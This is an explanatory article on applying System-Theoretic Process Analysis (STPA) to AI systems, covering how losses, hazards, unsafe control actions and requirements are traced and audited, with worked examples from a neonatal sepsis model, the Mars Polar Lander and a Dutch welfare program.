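# Tracing AI safety requirements back to unsafe control actions and stakeholder losses, and auditing AI decisions with the result

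## The chain from losses to requirements and what it is for

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which means working out how a system could cause harm before it does. It grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and analysts have used it on aircraft, nuclear power plants, chemical works and self-driving cars. The analyst starts with the outcomes that people with a stake in the system refuse to accept, then identifies the system states that could bring about those outcomes, and then the commands and omissions that could bring about those states. The analysis ends with requirements that engineers can build to and test. The analyst notes which earlier item each item came from.

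Those notes are the reason to try the method on AI. A company that puts a model into a hospital or a car makes many decisions about it, and after a few years nobody may remember why. If the links exist, someone can trace a requirement back to the harm it is meant to prevent, or start from a harm and ask what the company did about it.

The rows below use the example of a car that brakes by itself when something blocks the road. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) uses the loss and the hazard in the first two rows. The other rows are illustrative.

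| Item | In the car | Traces back to |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Loss of life or serious injury to people | (start of the chain) |
| Hazard | The car does not keep a safe distance from nearby objects | The loss |
| Unsafe control action | The brake controller does not brake when a stopped car blocks the lane ahead | The hazard |
| Loss scenario | The controller's software discards radar echoes from objects that are not moving, so it has no record of the stopped car | The unsafe control action |
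| Safety constraint | The brake controller must brake when a stopped car blocks the lane ahead | The unsafe control action |
| Requirement | At 50 km/h on a dry road, the brake controller shall start full braking at least 20 metres before a stopped car in its lane | The constraint and the scenario |

### What each item means

In their handbook of the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a *loss* as involving something that stakeholders value. Examples include death, injury, a leak of sensitive information, a ruined reputation and a failed mission. For a pump that lets patients dose themselves with painkillers, Thomas lists the patient's death or injury as one loss and unrelieved pain as another. Without the second, a pump that never delivered any drug would count as safe.

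A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of conditions outside it. Leveson and Thomas explain the difference between a hazard and a loss with a nuclear plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and on how close the nearest city is, which the plant's engineers can't control. They can control whether the plant releases the material, so the release is the hazard to prevent, even though it may harm nobody in favorable conditions.

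A *controller* is a person, team, organisation or program that decides and acts on something else, and a *control action* is what it does to direct that thing. A control action is an *unsafe control action* if giving or withholding it in a particular context leads to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas sort unsafe control actions into four types. Whether an action is unsafe depends mostly on the context, because designers would have left out a command that was dangerous in every context. For example, an aircraft needs to brake after landing but must not brake during a normal take-off, so an analyst cannot classify "the controller brakes" as safe or unsafe without saying when it happens.

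A *loss scenario* explains why a controller would give an unsafe command, or why a correct command would have no effect. In one of the handbook's aircraft scenarios, the automatic brakes stay off after landing because the wheel-speed signal briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid system is working, and the brake controller registers the aircraft as stopped. Leveson and Thomas want the full scenario written out and warn against listing single factors such as "sensor failure", which hides how the factors combine.

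We get a *safety constraint* by rewriting a hazard or an unsafe control action as a prohibition, or as a duty where the danger lies in doing nothing. This step is close to mechanical, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation". A constraint can also state what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway, for example, that someone or something must detect the violation and prevent a collision. Constraints leave the choice of solution open.

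A *requirement* goes further by specifying, in checkable terms, what a named component, person or process must do. Usage varies. Thomas calls an inverted hazard a requirement, while the handbook at one point reserves "requirement" for the system's goals and "constraint" for the limits on how to reach them. The checkable sense is more useful for tracing, because a tester can compare the requirement with a result and mark it as met or not met.

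"Chain" is a slight simplification. Thomas draws two columns, with losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios on the problem side, and constraints, requirements, procedures and test cases on the solution side. One constraint may guard against several hazards, and one hazard may lead to several losses. A *trace link* is any recorded connection between two of these items, or between an item and a design decision, a test or a log. The links also help the analysts. If stakeholders rank their losses, every item further down inherits a rank. An unsafe control action that leads to none of the listed hazards suggests that the list of hazards is incomplete.

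### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The chain has control actions in the middle, where an older method would have put broken parts, because it is based on a different theory of how accidents happen. Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which she set out at length in a 2012 book, treats safety as a problem of control. On this view, an accident happens when nobody and nothing keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. A broken part is one of several possible causes.

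The basic unit of the theory is a feedback loop. A controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback about the process's state. It uses the feedback to form a *process model*, its picture of what is going on, and a set of rules (the *control algorithm*) selects the next action based on that model. A process model can be a pilot's set of beliefs or, in a program, may be a few stored values. When the model is wrong, a controller can do something disastrous even if it follows its rules faithfully.

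Control loops are layered. Software controls the brakes, the crew controls the software, and air traffic control directs the crew. Leveson considers safety a property of the whole system. For example, the distance between two aircraft depends on both of them. She therefore doubts that engineers can establish safety by examining components one at a time and combining the results. This works only if the components behave the same alone as together and do not affect each other through feedback.

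Leveson and Thomas give an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Every parked car on a ferry moves with its engine off, so the devices worked as designed and disabled the rental cars. The cars could not leave the boats at the other end and held up the ferry system until enough tow trucks arrived.

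NASA's Mars Polar Lander was a costlier case. It reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. It was to slow down with a parachute and then with descent engines, which its software had to cut at touchdown. A magnetic sensor in each of the three legs was meant to detect the ground, but the sensors also tended to give a brief false signal earlier, when the legs unfolded while the lander still hung from its parachute. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the software accepted such a signal as a real touchdown if it lasted two consecutive readings. The software began to act on the sensor data 40 metres above the surface. At that point, according to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, the engines would have shut down at once and the lander would have hit the surface at 22 metres per second (about 80 km/h).

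Engineers on the project knew about the false signals. Leveson and Thomas write that this knowledge never got into the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded; its programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. In the Dr. Dobb's account, the requirements did include an instruction to ignore false signals but did not describe them, and the programmers failed to allow for them properly. In both accounts, the people who understood the sensor did not pass on what they knew in usable form to the people who wrote the code.

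In STPA's terms, the unsafe control action is "the landing software shuts down the descent engines while the lander is still above the ground". In the loss scenario, the unfolding of the legs leaves the software with a false record of a touchdown. The sensors behaved as they had in ground tests, and the engines would have stopped because they received a command to stop. Whether any component failed is partly a matter of wording, since the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, spoke of a software error. The lander sent no data during its descent, and according to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the investigators had little doubt about this explanation but could not positively rule out other causes.

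### Fault trees and failure mode analysis

Older methods leave traceable records too. In a *failure modes and effects analysis*, engineers list the parts of a system, how each could fail, and what would follow. A *fault tree* instead starts from an unwanted event and branches down, through "and" and "or", to the combinations of smaller events that could produce it. Anyone can trace one of these smaller events back up the tree to the unwanted event.

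Leveson and Thomas object to the kind of cause these methods lead analysts to look for. As they describe them, both methods treat an accident as the end of a series of failures, each with some probability. This works for a steel tank that bursts under pressure after moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, because engineers can put a barrier between any two of these steps or estimate how often each occurs. It works badly for software, which doesn't wear out at random. A program with a design flaw makes the same mistake every time the same conditions return. The objection clearly applies to AI. A model that gives a bad recommendation has usually computed what its training led it to compute, without anything in it breaking, and someone has then acted on the result.

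The lander's history makes the contrast less clear than the handbook suggests. After losing a sister craft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, JPL brought together more than 50 senior experts to look for anything that might go wrong with the landing. They built a fault tree that included a premature trigger of the touchdown sensor. The experts then considered how Lockheed Martin, the contractor, described the design and testing of the software, and had no remaining concerns. So a fault tree can include causes of this kind, at least when people look for them. The experts failed at the next step, which was checking the evidence that the design had dealt with the listed event. JPL later found that nobody had tested the touchdown software with the lander in its flight configuration. A reviewer who had insisted on seeing a test result for that branch would have had a decent chance of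 noticing this.

STPA's defenders can fairly reply that it can start much earlier, while a design is still a sketch and adding a sentence about false signals takes almost no effort. The experts' final report is dated 1 December 1999, two days before the landing, when the spacecraft was almost at Mars. Leveson and Thomas also say that STPA has found more causes than the older methods in every comparison, though they advocate the method. The lander by itself supports the more modest conclusion that a correct entry in a hazard analysis protects nobody until someone connects it to a requirement and connects that requirement to a test.

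### Where requirements traceability comes from

In software engineering, a 1984 IEEE standard called a specification traceable only if the origin of each requirement was clear. Most later work uses the 1994 definition by Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein, who described requirements traceability as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", both forwards and backwards. By its life they meant its origins, development, specification, use and later revision.

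Gotel and Finkelstein divide a requirement's life at the point where it enters the specification. After that point, engineers can link it to fairly tidy things such as code, models and tests. The earlier part consists of interviews, meeting minutes, arguments and compromises. These show why the requirement exists and who asked for it, but they are much harder to record because so little of this material has a fixed form. Gotel and Finkelstein thought that engineers were neglecting this earlier part.

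An STPA chain records part of that early history. The requirement exists because of an unsafe control action, which matters because of a hazard, which matters because of a loss that somebody declared unacceptable. *Backward tracing* means following these links up from a requirement or a decision to the losses, and *forward tracing* means following them down from the losses to the evidence. The chain does not show who was in the room when the stakeholders chose the losses or whose objection they overruled, so that information will be missing unless someone writes it down separately.

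Leveson had tried to record the reasons for a design before the STPA handbook existed. She observed that ordinary specifications come in layers, with one layer describing what a part does and the layer below describing how, and that a reader cannot work out the part's purpose from these descriptions. Leveson (2000), in *Intent Specifications*, proposed a format that orders the layers by purpose instead. *An Intent Specifications Model for a Robotic Software Control System*, by Navarro, Lundqvist and Leveson, describes seven levels, each linked to the relevant parts of the levels above and below, so that an engineer can look up what a line of the design is for. Such a link could have helped the lander's programmers, who, if Dr. Dobb's is right, had an instruction to ignore false signals but no description of where those signals came from.

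### Two meanings of "auditing AI decisions"

The phrase "auditing AI decisions" can refer to decisions that people made about an AI system or to decisions that the system made. Developers decide which losses to count, which data to train on, what confidence level triggers an alarm, and whether to release the system with a known weakness. The system's own decisions include individual outputs, such as a failure to issue a braking command on a particular occasion. The two kinds of audit require different evidence, and people who use the phrase do not always make clear which they mean.

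The chain is direct evidence about developers' decisions. According to Thomas, analysts can use loss scenarios to derive items such as design decisions, operator training, test cases and audits, each linked to its rationale and assumptions. An auditor can pick any of these items and ask for the reason behind it. A missing reason is itself a finding. The auditor still has to judge any reason on file, because a link proves only that someone connected two items, and the reason may be poor or may have been written after the fact.

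An auditor reviewing one of the system's decisions can use the chain to ask which unsafe control action the decision matches, which constraint should have prevented it, and whether the analysts had foreseen the scenario. The answers have to come from logs and from the people involved.

The chain does not explain what happened inside the model. In the case of the lander, investigators could read in the code that two consecutive readings count as a touchdown. A large neural network has no such line, only a very large number of numerical weights. An analyst can still write a scenario in which "the controller believed that the lane was clear", which may help in deciding what feedback the controller needs. But for a trained network, that scenario is a guess about a computation that STPA cannot inspect. Interpretability research studies how networks arrive at their outputs. An auditor may therefore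 establish that the developers foresaw a failure, wrote a requirement against it and tested for it, and still not know why the network gave that output for that input.

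## Choosing the losses and stating the hazards

Every link in an STPA chain leads back to a loss. If an outcome is missing from the list of losses, the chain contains no hazard, requirement or test for it, and an auditor who follows the links won't find the omission. The list is often only half a page long, so it is easy to rush.

### From stakeholders to losses

Leveson and Thomas derive losses from stakeholders in three steps. Analysts first list the stakeholders, such as users, producers, customers and operators. The stakeholders then say what they value and what they want the system to achieve. Finally, the analysts turn each answer into a loss, usually by putting "loss of" in front of it. For example, if an operator values its fleet, the analysts list "loss of aircraft". Management, customers or government regulations can also define the losses.

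An AI system can harm many people who never deal with it, unlike its users, producers, customers and operators. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, describes value sensitive design as an approach that accounts for human values throughout the design process. In the approach's vocabulary, as given in the *Glossary* to a set of University of Washington teaching cases, *direct stakeholders* interact with a technology, and *indirect stakeholders* are affected by it without using it. Institutions and whole societies can also be stakeholders, according to the chapter on *Methods* in the same collection.

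If a model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a ward for newborns, the physicians and nurses who see its alarms are direct stakeholders. The infants and their parents are indirect stakeholders, although the infants have by far the most to lose. Infants can't say what they value, so someone else has to say it for them, and a physician, a parent and a hospital lawyer might well give different answers.

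Leveson and Thomas add that a loss must name an outcome, never a component or a specific cause, which rules out "brake failure" and "human error". By the same rule, analysts of an AI system would list "an infant dies" rather than "the model misses a case". Leveson and Thomas also say that analysts should write down their assumptions, including any losses they deliberately excluded. This rule is probably the most useful one for an auditor, who otherwise can't tell whether the analysts rejected a missing loss or never thought of it.

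### Three AI systems and their losses

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) examines how well STPA carries over to machine learning by applying it to three systems. The first is a linear regression model, under development at a Dutch hospital, that estimates the likelihood of late-onset sepsis in preterm infants before a clinician suspects it. A physician would make the final decision, and during the study the model ran in "shadow mode", meaning that clinicians did not use its predictions. The second is a Canadian project to set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas, without a human approving each dose, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The third involves text-to-image models that artists use to sketch storyboards for videos.

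The lead author carried out the analyses, drawing on quite different information for each case. The sepsis analysis relied mainly on a published article and conversations with people who had helped build the system. For insulin, the lead author met regularly with two reinforcement-learning researchers for several months. The image case drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, including developers and artists. The lead author then checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, and the co-authors reviewed the results. This work produced a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Neither medical case involved interviews with patients or parents, so the values listed for them are second-hand.

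Rismani and colleagues sort the losses into three classes. *Safety-critical* losses, the traditional kind, are death, injury, and damage to property or the environment. *Performance-related* losses arise when the system works less well than people expect, or when someone loses money or reputation. *Sociotechnical* losses cover other harms to people and groups, such as a breach of privacy or an injustice.

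| Class of loss | Sepsis warning | Insulin dosing | Storyboard images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Infant's life or health | Patient's life or health | (none listed) |
| Performance-related | Time; physician's reputation | Efficiency; money | Efficiency; quality; reputation |
| Sociotechnical | Patient privacy | Quality of life | Creativity; diversity; accessibility |

The classes are loose, and it matters little whether a physician's reputation belongs under performance. They are more useful as prompts, because engineers who start from "safety" may list only injuries. For the sociotechnical class, Rismani and colleagues direct analysts to published taxonomies of algorithmic harm, regulations and participatory research with affected communities. *E-LENS* (2025), another adaptation of STPA to AI, also gives fairness as an example of something stakeholders can lose. A PHASE analysis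 usually lists four to six losses, and ten at most.

Even a list this short can become inconsistent. The study's supplement gives the sepsis case a fifth loss, quality (L5), that is missing from the main paper. One passage of the supplement then mentions "equity (L5)", although no loss on the list is about equity, so a reader who followed that reference would reach the wrong loss.

### Drawing the system boundary

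A hazard is a state of the system, so analysts have to decide what the system includes before they can state one. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts that the designers have some control over. The Eclipse Foundation's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, which adapts the method to software, calls the system boundary an arbitrary construct that may mark only a division of responsibility. It also notes that software can't harm anyone until it runs, so the losses may only make sense for the larger system around it.

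Rismani and colleagues found that a boundary around the model alone was of limited use, because developers control the data and the design choices but have much less control over what the model learns from them. They drew boundaries around processes instead. The sepsis case has one for collecting and processing data, one for developing and evaluating the model, and one for clinical use. Each has its own hazards, such as a mislabelled training set in the first and a late diagnosis in the last. For the image generator, "use of the demo" was too vague to show who could prevent what, so they narrowed it to making and distributing a particular storyboard, where somebody chooses the prompts, filters screen the images, and somebody decides whether to publish.

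PHASE also lets analysts set the system boundary according to how much they know about each part. This is practical, but it can exclude whatever a supplier refuses to disclose. A partial remedy is the Eclipse Foundation's advice to record hazards that the designers cannot control, because someone else may need to manage them.

As a worked example, suppose a hospital uses a sepsis model like the Dutch one. The system boundary, drawn here for illustration, includes the model, the patient data it receives, the physicians and nurses, the ordering of tests and drugs, and the medical records. It excludes how aggressive the bacterium is and how well the infant can fight it. If the boundary included only the model, the main hazard would become "the model gives a low score to an infant with sepsis", and the analysis would miss a physician who dismisses a correct alarm. Rismani and colleagues similarly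 argue that auditors who test only the model could find its accuracy acceptable even though clinicians misread or overtrust its alerts.

### Writing the hazards

Leveson and Thomas state a hazard as a system, an unsafe condition, and links to the losses it could cause. The links usually appear in square brackets at the end. The table below applies this form to the hospital. The four losses come from the main table of Rismani and colleagues, with "time" narrowed to staff time. The three hazards and their links are constructed for this example.

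| Identifier | Statement |
|---|---|
| L-1 | Death or injury of an infant |
| L-2 | Loss of staff time |
| L-3 | Loss of the physician's reputation |
| L-4 | Loss of patient privacy |
| H-1 | An infant with developing sepsis stays untested [L-1, L-3] |
| H-2 | An infant without sepsis gets needless tests or drugs [L-1, L-2] |
| H-3 | Unauthorised people can read patient records [L-4] |

The first two hazards, H-1 and H-2, both link to L-1 because late treatment and unnecessary treatment can each injure an infant. Late-onset sepsis looks much like other conditions of newborns, and laboratory tests tend to confirm it only once it is well advanced. Physicians therefore often start antibiotics on suspicion, and these drugs have side effects.

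None of the hazards mentions the model, an alarm or a physician. Leveson and Thomas insist on this because naming a cause at this stage narrows the search for others. H-1 could occur because the model gave no alarm, a tired physician ignored one, or nobody sent the blood sample to the laboratory. The later steps of the analysis are meant to find all of these causes.

H-3 counts as a hazard even if no unauthorised person ever looks at the records, since the worst case includes someone who does. But a hazard must also be a state that the system should never be in. Leveson and Thomas exclude "aircraft in flight" because aircraft are meant to fly, even though every mid-air collision requires it. For the same reason, "an infant is in intensive care" is not a hazard.

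They warn against the word "unsafe" too, because the hazards are supposed to define what unsafe means. One of PHASE's hazards for the image generator, "System generates an unsafe image", is usable only because the brackets after it add "with adult content". They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, merging hazards once there are more than about seven to ten. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), an STPA of how people might lose control of advanced AI, lists eight hazards. Rismani and colleagues suggest starting with two to six.

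Their own hazards for clinical use of the sepsis model don't all follow the handbook. The first is that the physician does not understand the algorithm's output. Leveson and Thomas list "operator is distracted" among the causes that people mistake for hazards. By that standard, the physician's misunderstanding belongs in a loss scenario that explains H-1 or H-2. In practice, treating misunderstanding as the hazard leaves out a physician who understands the output but has no time to act on it.

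The links are also judgements. Rismani and colleagues connect a mistaken sepsis diagnosis, followed by antibiotics, to injury and reputation but not to time, while H-2 links to time but not to reputation. Either choice is defensible, because treating a healthy infant takes up nurses' hours and may also embarrass the physician.

### When stakeholders disagree

The handbook allows any loss that is unacceptable to any stakeholder, so a dispute about whether an outcome matters is easily settled by adding it to the list. Disputes over how much of one hazard to accept in order to reduce another come later and are harder to settle. If the hospital makes its model raise alarms at a lower level of risk, fewer infants with sepsis will go untested (H-1), but more healthy ones will get needless tests and drugs (H-2). Ranking the losses doesn't help, because both hazards can lead to L-1. The physicians,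 the parents and the hospital's management would have to decide how many needless treatments one early diagnosis is worth, and STPA does not supply that number. Rismani and colleagues say that writing down the losses starts a discussion and creates a need for consensus on which harms come first, but their guideline has no step for reaching it.

Brief wording can also hide a disagreement. In the insulin case, the patients want their care to cost less, while the physician, among other aims, wants to maximise income. Both values seem to end up in a single entry, "loss of money", with no mention of whose money. An analyst could satisfy that entry by protecting either party at the other's expense.

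People sometimes agree that an outcome is bad but disagree about whether it is a loss or a hazard. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe two views of humans losing control of AI systems. Some people consider this a harm in itself, whatever happens next, which makes it a loss in STPA's terms. The more common view is that it is a dangerous state that may lead to harm, which makes it a hazard. Analysts who take the second view have more work to do, because they must also name the further losses and explain how loss of control would lead to them.

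### People missing from the list

Rismani and colleagues name parents as stakeholders in the sepsis case but leave parents and nurses out of the diagram of clinical use to keep it simple. Schuitmaker, Reuvers and colleagues (2026) later used the same sepsis model as one of two examples in three focus groups with 18 Dutch parents whose children had been in neonatal intensive care (*Parents’ Perspectives on the Use and Development of Predictive AI in Neonatology*). The parents generally welcomed the model, and many expected short-term predictions to reduce overtreatment with drugs such as antibiotics.

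They also had worries that fit none of the four losses. Some feared false hope or needless stress. Some thought physicians might follow the model instead of listening to parents, or that parents, especially first-time ones, would stop trusting their intuition. Most wanted to know if the hospital was using AI, though they differed on whether it should tell them at admission or only once the AI had influenced a decision.

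One parent had recognised a child's pneumonia when the monitors gave no alarm. This suggests that analysts should divide the parents' concerns in two. The first is that a physician who stops listening to parents may leave a sick infant untested, which is a possible cause of H-1 and already leads to L-1. The second is that parents may be shut out of decisions about their own child. This is bad for them even if the infant recovers, so it would need a new loss, L-5.

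The focus groups can't show how common these concerns are, because 16 of the 18 participants were women, half had a master's degree, all came through a patient organisation, and they were discussing a hypothetical use of the model. But the focus groups do show that the list has gaps that medical staff might not fill. In *Health Care Professionals' and Parents' Perspectives on the Use of AI*, a study of pain monitoring for newborns, professionals and parents both worried about accuracy and overreliance, but the need for help interpreting a constant stream of readings came from the parents.

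De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) observe in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* that safety analysts usually consult insiders. For an STPA of Avola, a rule-based program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits, they brought in two people from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations, alongside four municipal employees. The outsiders asked how the city handled complaints in practice and what would happen if the data on a citizen were out of date. The finished analysis lists being unable to contest a decision as a loss. De Troya and colleagues say the city's public register of algorithms alone would not have revealed the scenarios they found.

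Participation was limited even there. The outsiders commented on a map of the system, and the researchers wrote the analysis afterwards. No benefit claimants took part. De Troya and colleagues defend working with intermediaries by arguing that people know when they are suffering an injustice but often need legal or technical expertise to prove it. That argument is reasonable, but the ombudsman's staff had doubts about the exercise itself, and one of them remarked that the contact between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

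Society at large is harder to consult. In the image case, the losses came from what artists, software engineers and responsible-AI staff said they valued. The analysis identified non-consensual sexual imagery as a danger, but the list includes no loss for the person whose face appears in such an image. The closest is "reputation", by which the people consulted meant the reputation of the artist, the development team or the company. Harm to the person shown therefore counts only as damage to someone else's reputation. Barrett and colleagues show that the list can be broader, since the losses they consider include human extinction, economic collapse and authoritarian control.

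The hospital has a smaller problem of the same kind. Needless antibiotics help resistant bacteria spread, and the patients harmed may be elsewhere, years later, where L-1 to L-4 do not cover them. One ward adds very little to this harm, so its managers have little reason to include the loss themselves. A regulator would have more reason, and the handbook lets regulations define losses.

### Whose values the list contains

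Critics can object that the analysis is less objective than its tables make it look, because whoever writes the losses decides what counts as harm, and every hazard and requirement derived from them then looks like an engineering result. Rismani and colleagues largely concede this. They write that analysts' views and values affect the outcome, and that analysts who are free to include social factors are also free to leave them out. They respond that an explicit list lets others see and challenge omissions, whereas many companies choose which harms to address through internal policies and informal conversations.

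The sepsis case supports this answer. Rismani and colleagues published the list of four losses, so anyone can compare it with the parents' worries and see what is missing. Outsiders can't do this when a company keeps its list private. The public register entry for Avola stated that the city had assessed the program's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but not what the assessments found or who took part. When de Troya and colleagues obtained the fundamental-rights assessment, they found that its answer on error rates contained no figure, only the claim that errors were too marginal to quantify.

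Rismani and colleagues also suggest having several analysts, deliberately diverse if possible, work separately and compare their lists. This should catch one person's blind spots, but it will do less about those that colleagues share, and a team employed by the developer may share quite a few. Bringing in outsiders helps more, provided they see the draft before the design is fixed and someone has to answer them in writing. If the hospital's parents asked for an L-5 and the management refused, the record should contain the request, the name of the person who refused it, and the reason.

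## Mapping who controls what and finding unsafe control actions

In the second step of STPA, analysts work out who could cause or prevent the hazards. They draw a *control structure*, a diagram of the people, teams and programs that make decisions inside the system boundary. In the third step, they ask in what circumstances each decision would lead to a hazard.

### Drawing a control structure

Leveson and Thomas put the controllers with the most authority at the top of the diagram and the physical process at the bottom. Downward arrows are control actions, and upward arrows are feedback. Sideways arrows show information passed between colleagues when neither is directing the other.

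The diagram includes people and organisations alongside machines. For a self-driving car under test, Thomas includes program managers, lawyers, test planners and trainers as well as the safety driver and the car. A second diagram shows the car's sensors and driving software, and a third shows the parts of that software that detect objects, predict their paths and plan a route. Starting with few details keeps the first diagram readable. Rismani and colleagues suggest three or four controllers and controlled processes (the things that controllers act on) for a first attempt, with four or five control actions.

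Leveson and Thomas decide which arrows to draw by working from each controller's responsibilities. For example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes when the wheels skid, so its process model, its representation of what it controls, must include whether they are skidding. Keeping that model up to date requires feedback on wheel speed. Analysts who repeat this reasoning for every responsibility may find a controller that has to act without the feedback it needs, or feedback that goes to someone who can't act on it.

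An arrow means only that one party can send something to another, not that the message always arrives or that anyone obeys it. It isn't always obvious whether an arrow represents control or feedback. A high-temperature signal may cause a controller to switch on a fan, and a pilot who declares an emergency obliges air traffic control to respond. Leveson and Thomas count both as feedback, because triggering a response is different from having authority. A controller pursues a goal, supervises what lies below it and can intervene.

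The table below gives an illustrative control structure for the hospital. The alert threshold is the level of estimated risk at which the model sends an alert. "Clinician" covers physicians and nurses. In this example, the ward's rules require a clinician to examine an infant promptly after an alert but let the clinician decide whether to order a test.

| Controller | Control action | Acts on | Needs to know | Feedback |
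|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital committee | Approves an update to the model | Development team | Whether the new version works on this ward | Test results; incident reports |
| Development team | Sets the alert threshold | Model | How many cases the model misses and how many alerts are false | Alert log; laboratory results |
| Model | Sends an alert | Clinician | How likely it is that an infant is developing sepsis | Patient data |
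| Clinician | Orders a test | Laboratory | Whether an infant may have sepsis | Infant's condition; test results |

Parents have no row because they don't direct anyone here. But a parent who notices a change in a child has information that the clinician needs, so the diagram should have a sideways arrow from parent to clinician.

Even a structure this small can expose a weakness. The model produces no alert for a case it misses, so the development team can't identify missed cases from the alert log alone. The team also needs the laboratory's list of confirmed infections. If the laboratory sends its results only to the clinicians, the team will hear about false alerts but not missed cases, and may well respond by raising the threshold.

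### When an adviser becomes a controller

The ward's rule about examining infants determines whether an alarm is a control action. Rismani and colleagues drew two diagrams for clinical use of the Dutch sepsis model, with the same model and output in both. In one, physicians may ignore the system, so they are at the top and its alarms reach them as feedback. In the other, the hospital requires physicians to use the system, so the system is above them and its alarms are control actions.

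Rismani and colleagues conclude that an AI component has no fixed role, and they advise analysts to draw the role it has in its setting. Barrett and colleagues likewise say that AI can be a controller or part of a process that others control. The insulin program is a controller because it sets the dose and time of delivery, and the pump then delivers the insulin. The patient cannot send feedback directly to the program or the pump, and only a glucose monitor reports on the patient's state.

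Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results. If an analyst labels the alert as feedback, the third step of STPA won't cover a missing alert, but the fourth step looks at missing feedback and should find the same danger. That seems right for finding dangers, but a wrong label can still matter to an auditor, because the diagram also records who had authority. For example, a hospital might call its model advisory but make physicians justify in writing every alert they dismiss, which would give the model much of a controller's power and leave the physicians with all of the responsibility.

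### Four ways to be unsafe, and how to write them down

Analysts check every control action in the diagram against four possibilities:

1. Not giving it leads to a hazard.
2. Giving it leads to a hazard.
3. Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order leads to a hazard.
4. Continuing it for too long, or stopping it too soon, leads to a hazard.

Leveson and Thomas call this list provably complete. The second type also covers commands with the wrong amount or direction, such as braking too weakly or on one side only. The fourth applies only to actions with a duration. If engineers replace one continuous braking command with separate "start" and "stop" commands, the fourth type no longer applies, and the danger of braking too briefly becomes a stop command that comes too early. So it matters little which type a danger goes under, as long as the analyst has considered all four. Barrett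 and colleagues expect wrong timing and wrong duration to be especially hard to deal with when people control AI, because people and AI can work at such different speeds.

Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe control action (UCA) in five parts: the source, the type, the control action, the context and the link to a hazard. The hospital's UCA-1 is "The model (source) does not send (type) an alert (control action) while sepsis develops in an untested infant (context) [H-1] (link)."

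The context has to be the true state of the world. Leveson and Thomas warn against replacing it with the outcome or with the controller's beliefs. "The model sends no alert and the infant dies" leaves out the circumstances that made an alert necessary, which engineers must know before they can write a requirement. "The model sends no alert when it rates the infant as low-risk" partly explains the error, and explanations belong in the loss scenarios.

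The sample tables in the PHASE guideline are less specific. One covers COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The UCA in that table is that the judge enters incorrect information, and the context column contains only the statement that the judge enters the required data. An engineer could hardly design a check from this entry because it doesn't specify which data matter or when an error would be dangerous.

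A UCA belongs on the list even if it causes harm only sometimes or a safeguard elsewhere might prevent it. For example, a nurse may notice a sick infant without an alert, but UCA-1 is still listed because STPA assumes the worst case, such as a night when the nurse is busy with another emergency.

### Listing the contexts systematically

Analysts can use the four types to work out what to ask about each action, but they still have to think of the contexts. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) sets out a procedure for finding them. The analyst picks a control action and lists the variables that affect the decision to give it, along with the values each can take. The analyst then builds a *context table* with one row for every combination of values. For each row, the analyst decides whether it would be hazardous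 to give the action, to give it too early or too late, or not to give it.

Here is a small context table for the hospital's alerts, with two variables:

| Is sepsis developing? | Has a clinician ordered a test? | Is sending an alert hazardous? | Is sending no alert hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Yes [H-1] |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | Yes [H-2] | No |
| No | Yes | Yes [H-2] | No |

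Without a table, most people would think of the missed case and the false alert, but fewer would think of a false alert for an infant whose test is already under way. That alert could persuade a clinician to start antibiotics before the result arrives.

Thomas applied the procedure to a valve that shuts off the steam leaving a nuclear plant's steam generator. Four conditions matter: whether a generator tube has ruptured, whether the main feedwater pipe leaks, whether the main steam line leaks, and whether other systems can provide enough cooling. Each is either true or false, so there are 16 combinations. If nothing has ruptured or leaked, closing the valve shuts the reactor down unnecessarily. If something has, and the other cooling is adequate, the operator should close the valve.

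Seven of the 16 combinations involve a rupture or leak and too little cooling. In these, Thomas marks both closing the valve and leaving it open as hazardous. No rule about the valve alone can make those situations safe, so the designers have to prevent them or decide in advance which danger is worse. Thomas found a similar conflict with the doors of an automated train. In an emergency, passengers may need to get out, but opening the doors while the train is moving is dangerous. The suggested solution is to let passengers escape into other cars while the brakes stop the train.

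Thomas also recommends writing down the reasoning for the rows that turn out to be safe, which analysts tend to skip when they list dangers from memory. An auditor can then tell that the analysts considered a context and dismissed it. A full table also makes mistakes easier to find, because every combination should appear exactly once. In Thomas's table for leaving the valve open, the combination of no leak, no rupture and adequate cooling appears twice, while the same combination with inadequate cooling is missing, evidently because of a misprint.

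The drawback of this procedure, which Thomas calls "brute-force", is the amount of work. The number of rows is the product of the number of values each variable can take, so ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 rows for a single control action. Thomas proposes algorithms and shortcuts for large tables, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) uses a language model to help complete the analysis.

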